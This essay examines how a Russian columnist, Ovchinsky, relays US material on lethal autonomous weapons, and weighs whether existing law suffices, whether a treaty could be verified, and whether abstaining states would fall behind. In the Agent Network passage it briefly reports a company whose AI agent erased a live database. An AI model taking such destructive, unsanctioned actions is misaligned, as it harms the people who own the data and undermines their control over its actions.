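Ovchinsky's column appeared online early on 20 November, the last scheduled day of the conference. Two of its paragraphs, translated from the Congressional Research Service, concern lethal autonomous weapons. According to them, no national or international law prohibits developing these weapons, and more than 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban "on ethical grounds", while others want formal regulation or guidelines.

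The passage quotes General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told senators in 2017 that he didn't think it reasonable to trust robots with the choice of whether to take a human life. It also describes Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which sets guidelines meant to keep autonomous weapons within the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

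This is a fair short introduction, but it leaves out a great deal, including the conference then ending in Geneva, the Red Cross appeal and Russia's own position. Ethics is the only reason it gives for a ban, though supporters also make arguments based on law and accountability. The figure of 30 countries resembles Russell's from 2022. It isn't strictly comparable with the campaign's 98, because a state can want binding rules without wanting a complete ban. But a reader would probably conclude that only a small minority of countries is pressing for action, when most of the convention's members are.

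The American researchers issued their review a week before the conference ended, so they are responsible for some of these gaps. Ovchinsky could have filled them with a bracketed note, like the one he added elsewhere in the column. He may have had no view on a treaty, lacked the time, or not wanted to share his view.

The translation makes the problem worse by starting with "lethal autonomous weapon systems" and then switching to "systems for the automatic use of weapons", while keeping the English abbreviation LAWS for both. A gun fired by a tripwire is automatic, but it uses no recognition software. The passage also omits the best-known requirement of the Pentagon directive, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Without it, a Russian reader can't see that the American rules address human control, or how vaguely they do so.

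His other columns discuss regulation without mentioning a treaty. In the July column, the Pentagon promises to test and oversee Agent Network, its set of AI tools for commanders, so that the system respects American legal and ethical obligations. George Dougherty, the retired colonel quoted there, wants documented rules for AI-based command systems. Ilya Pashkov, the software founder, gives a reason for such rules when he mentions a company whose agent erased a live database.

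The October column repeats an arms industry argument that the US government should be careful in regulating autonomous systems for defence, and that export rules should give manufacturers access to a world market of 100 billion dollars a year. The July column supports stricter rules, so Ovchinsky was probably translating material that interested him at the time rather than giving his own opinions.

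It is not known whether Ovchinsky has covered the open letters on autonomous weapons. In one of them, Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), technology companies welcomed the convention's new expert group and accepted a special responsibility because others could use their technology to build autonomous weapons. The letter exists in Russian, so language would not have prevented him from reading it. His books or older articles may discuss it. Without a dated statement from those years, there is no way to tell whether his opinion of a treaty has changed.

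### Is existing law enough?

Russia's legal argument is better than campaigners sometimes admit. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Russia but not the United States, also requires states to review every new weapon for legality. If a drone can't tell an ambulance from an army lorry, using it on a road used by both is already illegal, and a new treaty would only repeat that ban.

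An autonomous weapon can work correctly and still harm civilians, because it may strike some time after a person launches it. Suppose a commander sees only military traffic on a road at six in the morning and launches a drone that can circle for 40 minutes while it searches for targets. At half past six, a bus full of evacuees pulls up beside an army lorry. The drone correctly identifies the lorry and dives, and the explosion also destroys the bus.

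The same protocol obliges an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. In this case nobody noticed, because nobody was watching. A Russian lawyer could reply that the commander broke the law at six by launching a weapon he could neither watch nor recall. That may be right, but existing law gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the launch would have been acceptable if the weapon had operated for only ten minutes, or over an empty desert road. Each army decides such questions for itself, usually in secret. A treaty could set limits on time, area and type of target that outsiders could at least read.

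States have also banned particular weapons that general law already covered. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, and Russia later joined it. The argument that existing law already applies would have counted against that protocol too, though Russia may have good reasons to treat autonomous weapons differently.

On whether a treaty should limit autonomous weapons, Ovchinsky offers only a translated sentence that no law prohibits developing them, and he does not comment on it. Campaigners could read it as a gap in the law that should be closed, while the Foreign Ministry could read it as a freedom to protect.

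### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles and, with more difficulty, look for chemical weapons. But an autonomous drone may be physically identical to one that waits for an operator's approval. The difference might be a single software setting, which an army could change after the inspectors leave.

Ovchinsky's October column contains evidence for this worry, though it doesn't mention verification. It describes rapidly updated software as the main source of military advantage and lists civilian uses for the same autonomous systems, such as inspecting infrastructure and responding to emergencies. An inspector would therefore learn very little from visiting a factory that makes them.

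Advocates of a treaty can answer that rules on use are easier to check than rules on possession. States could require each weapon to store the operator's name, the time of approval and the image the operator saw. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the record. An army could forge it or claim the explosion destroyed it, but forging thousands of consistent records is harder than changing a setting, and someone involved may reveal the forgery.

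Arms treaties have a mixed record. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it, which is a strong reason not to rely on signatures alone. Yet most members appear to have kept the ban, and a treaty gives officers and engineers inside a government a rule to cite when they object. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be poorly verified. Whether that would be worse than no treaty depends largely on how much a country could gain by cheating undetected.

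### Would a state that abstains fall behind?

An army could gain from cheating on a treaty because jamming can cut off a remotely piloted drone while an autonomous one keeps flying. Suppose one army launches 100 piloted drones and another launches 100 autonomous ones. Under jamming, 30 of the piloted drones arrive, compared with 80 of the autonomous ones. Generals are unlikely to give up that advantage just because a rival promises to do the same.

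This comparison overstates the advantage of autonomous weapons, however, because an army that gave them up could still use homing drones, for which a soldier picks the target before the link fails. If 65 in a hundred of those arrive, the army would have 15 fewer arrivals per hundred drones than with autonomous weapons, not 50 fewer. These numbers are invented, and the gap would widen if soldiers could no longer find targets from a distance or if swarms became too large for people to direct. The example still shows why a treaty that permitted homing drones would be easier to sign than one against all military AI.

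Kozyulin's slide set *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military artificial intelligence") illustrates the fear of falling behind with a historical table headed "technological predetermination". The table pairs railways and the telegraph with Germany's Schlieffen Plan for a short war, and aircraft with strategic bombing. The railway example also suggests the opposite lesson, because Germany built its plan around the new technology and got the long war the plan was supposed to prevent.

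The ban on landmines is a more recent example. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Countries find it hard to keep a ban that their most likely enemy hasn't signed, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without the leading military powers would have the same problem. This is the best argument for drafting the treaty in Geneva, where Russia and the United States have to agree, although that requirement also makes drafting slow.

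Ovchinsky has not been found arguing either that Russia should build the same autonomous weapons as the United States or that a treaty should stop both countries from building them. His attention to rivalry between the great powers does not show which he would prefer, because someone alarmed by American programmes could want either.
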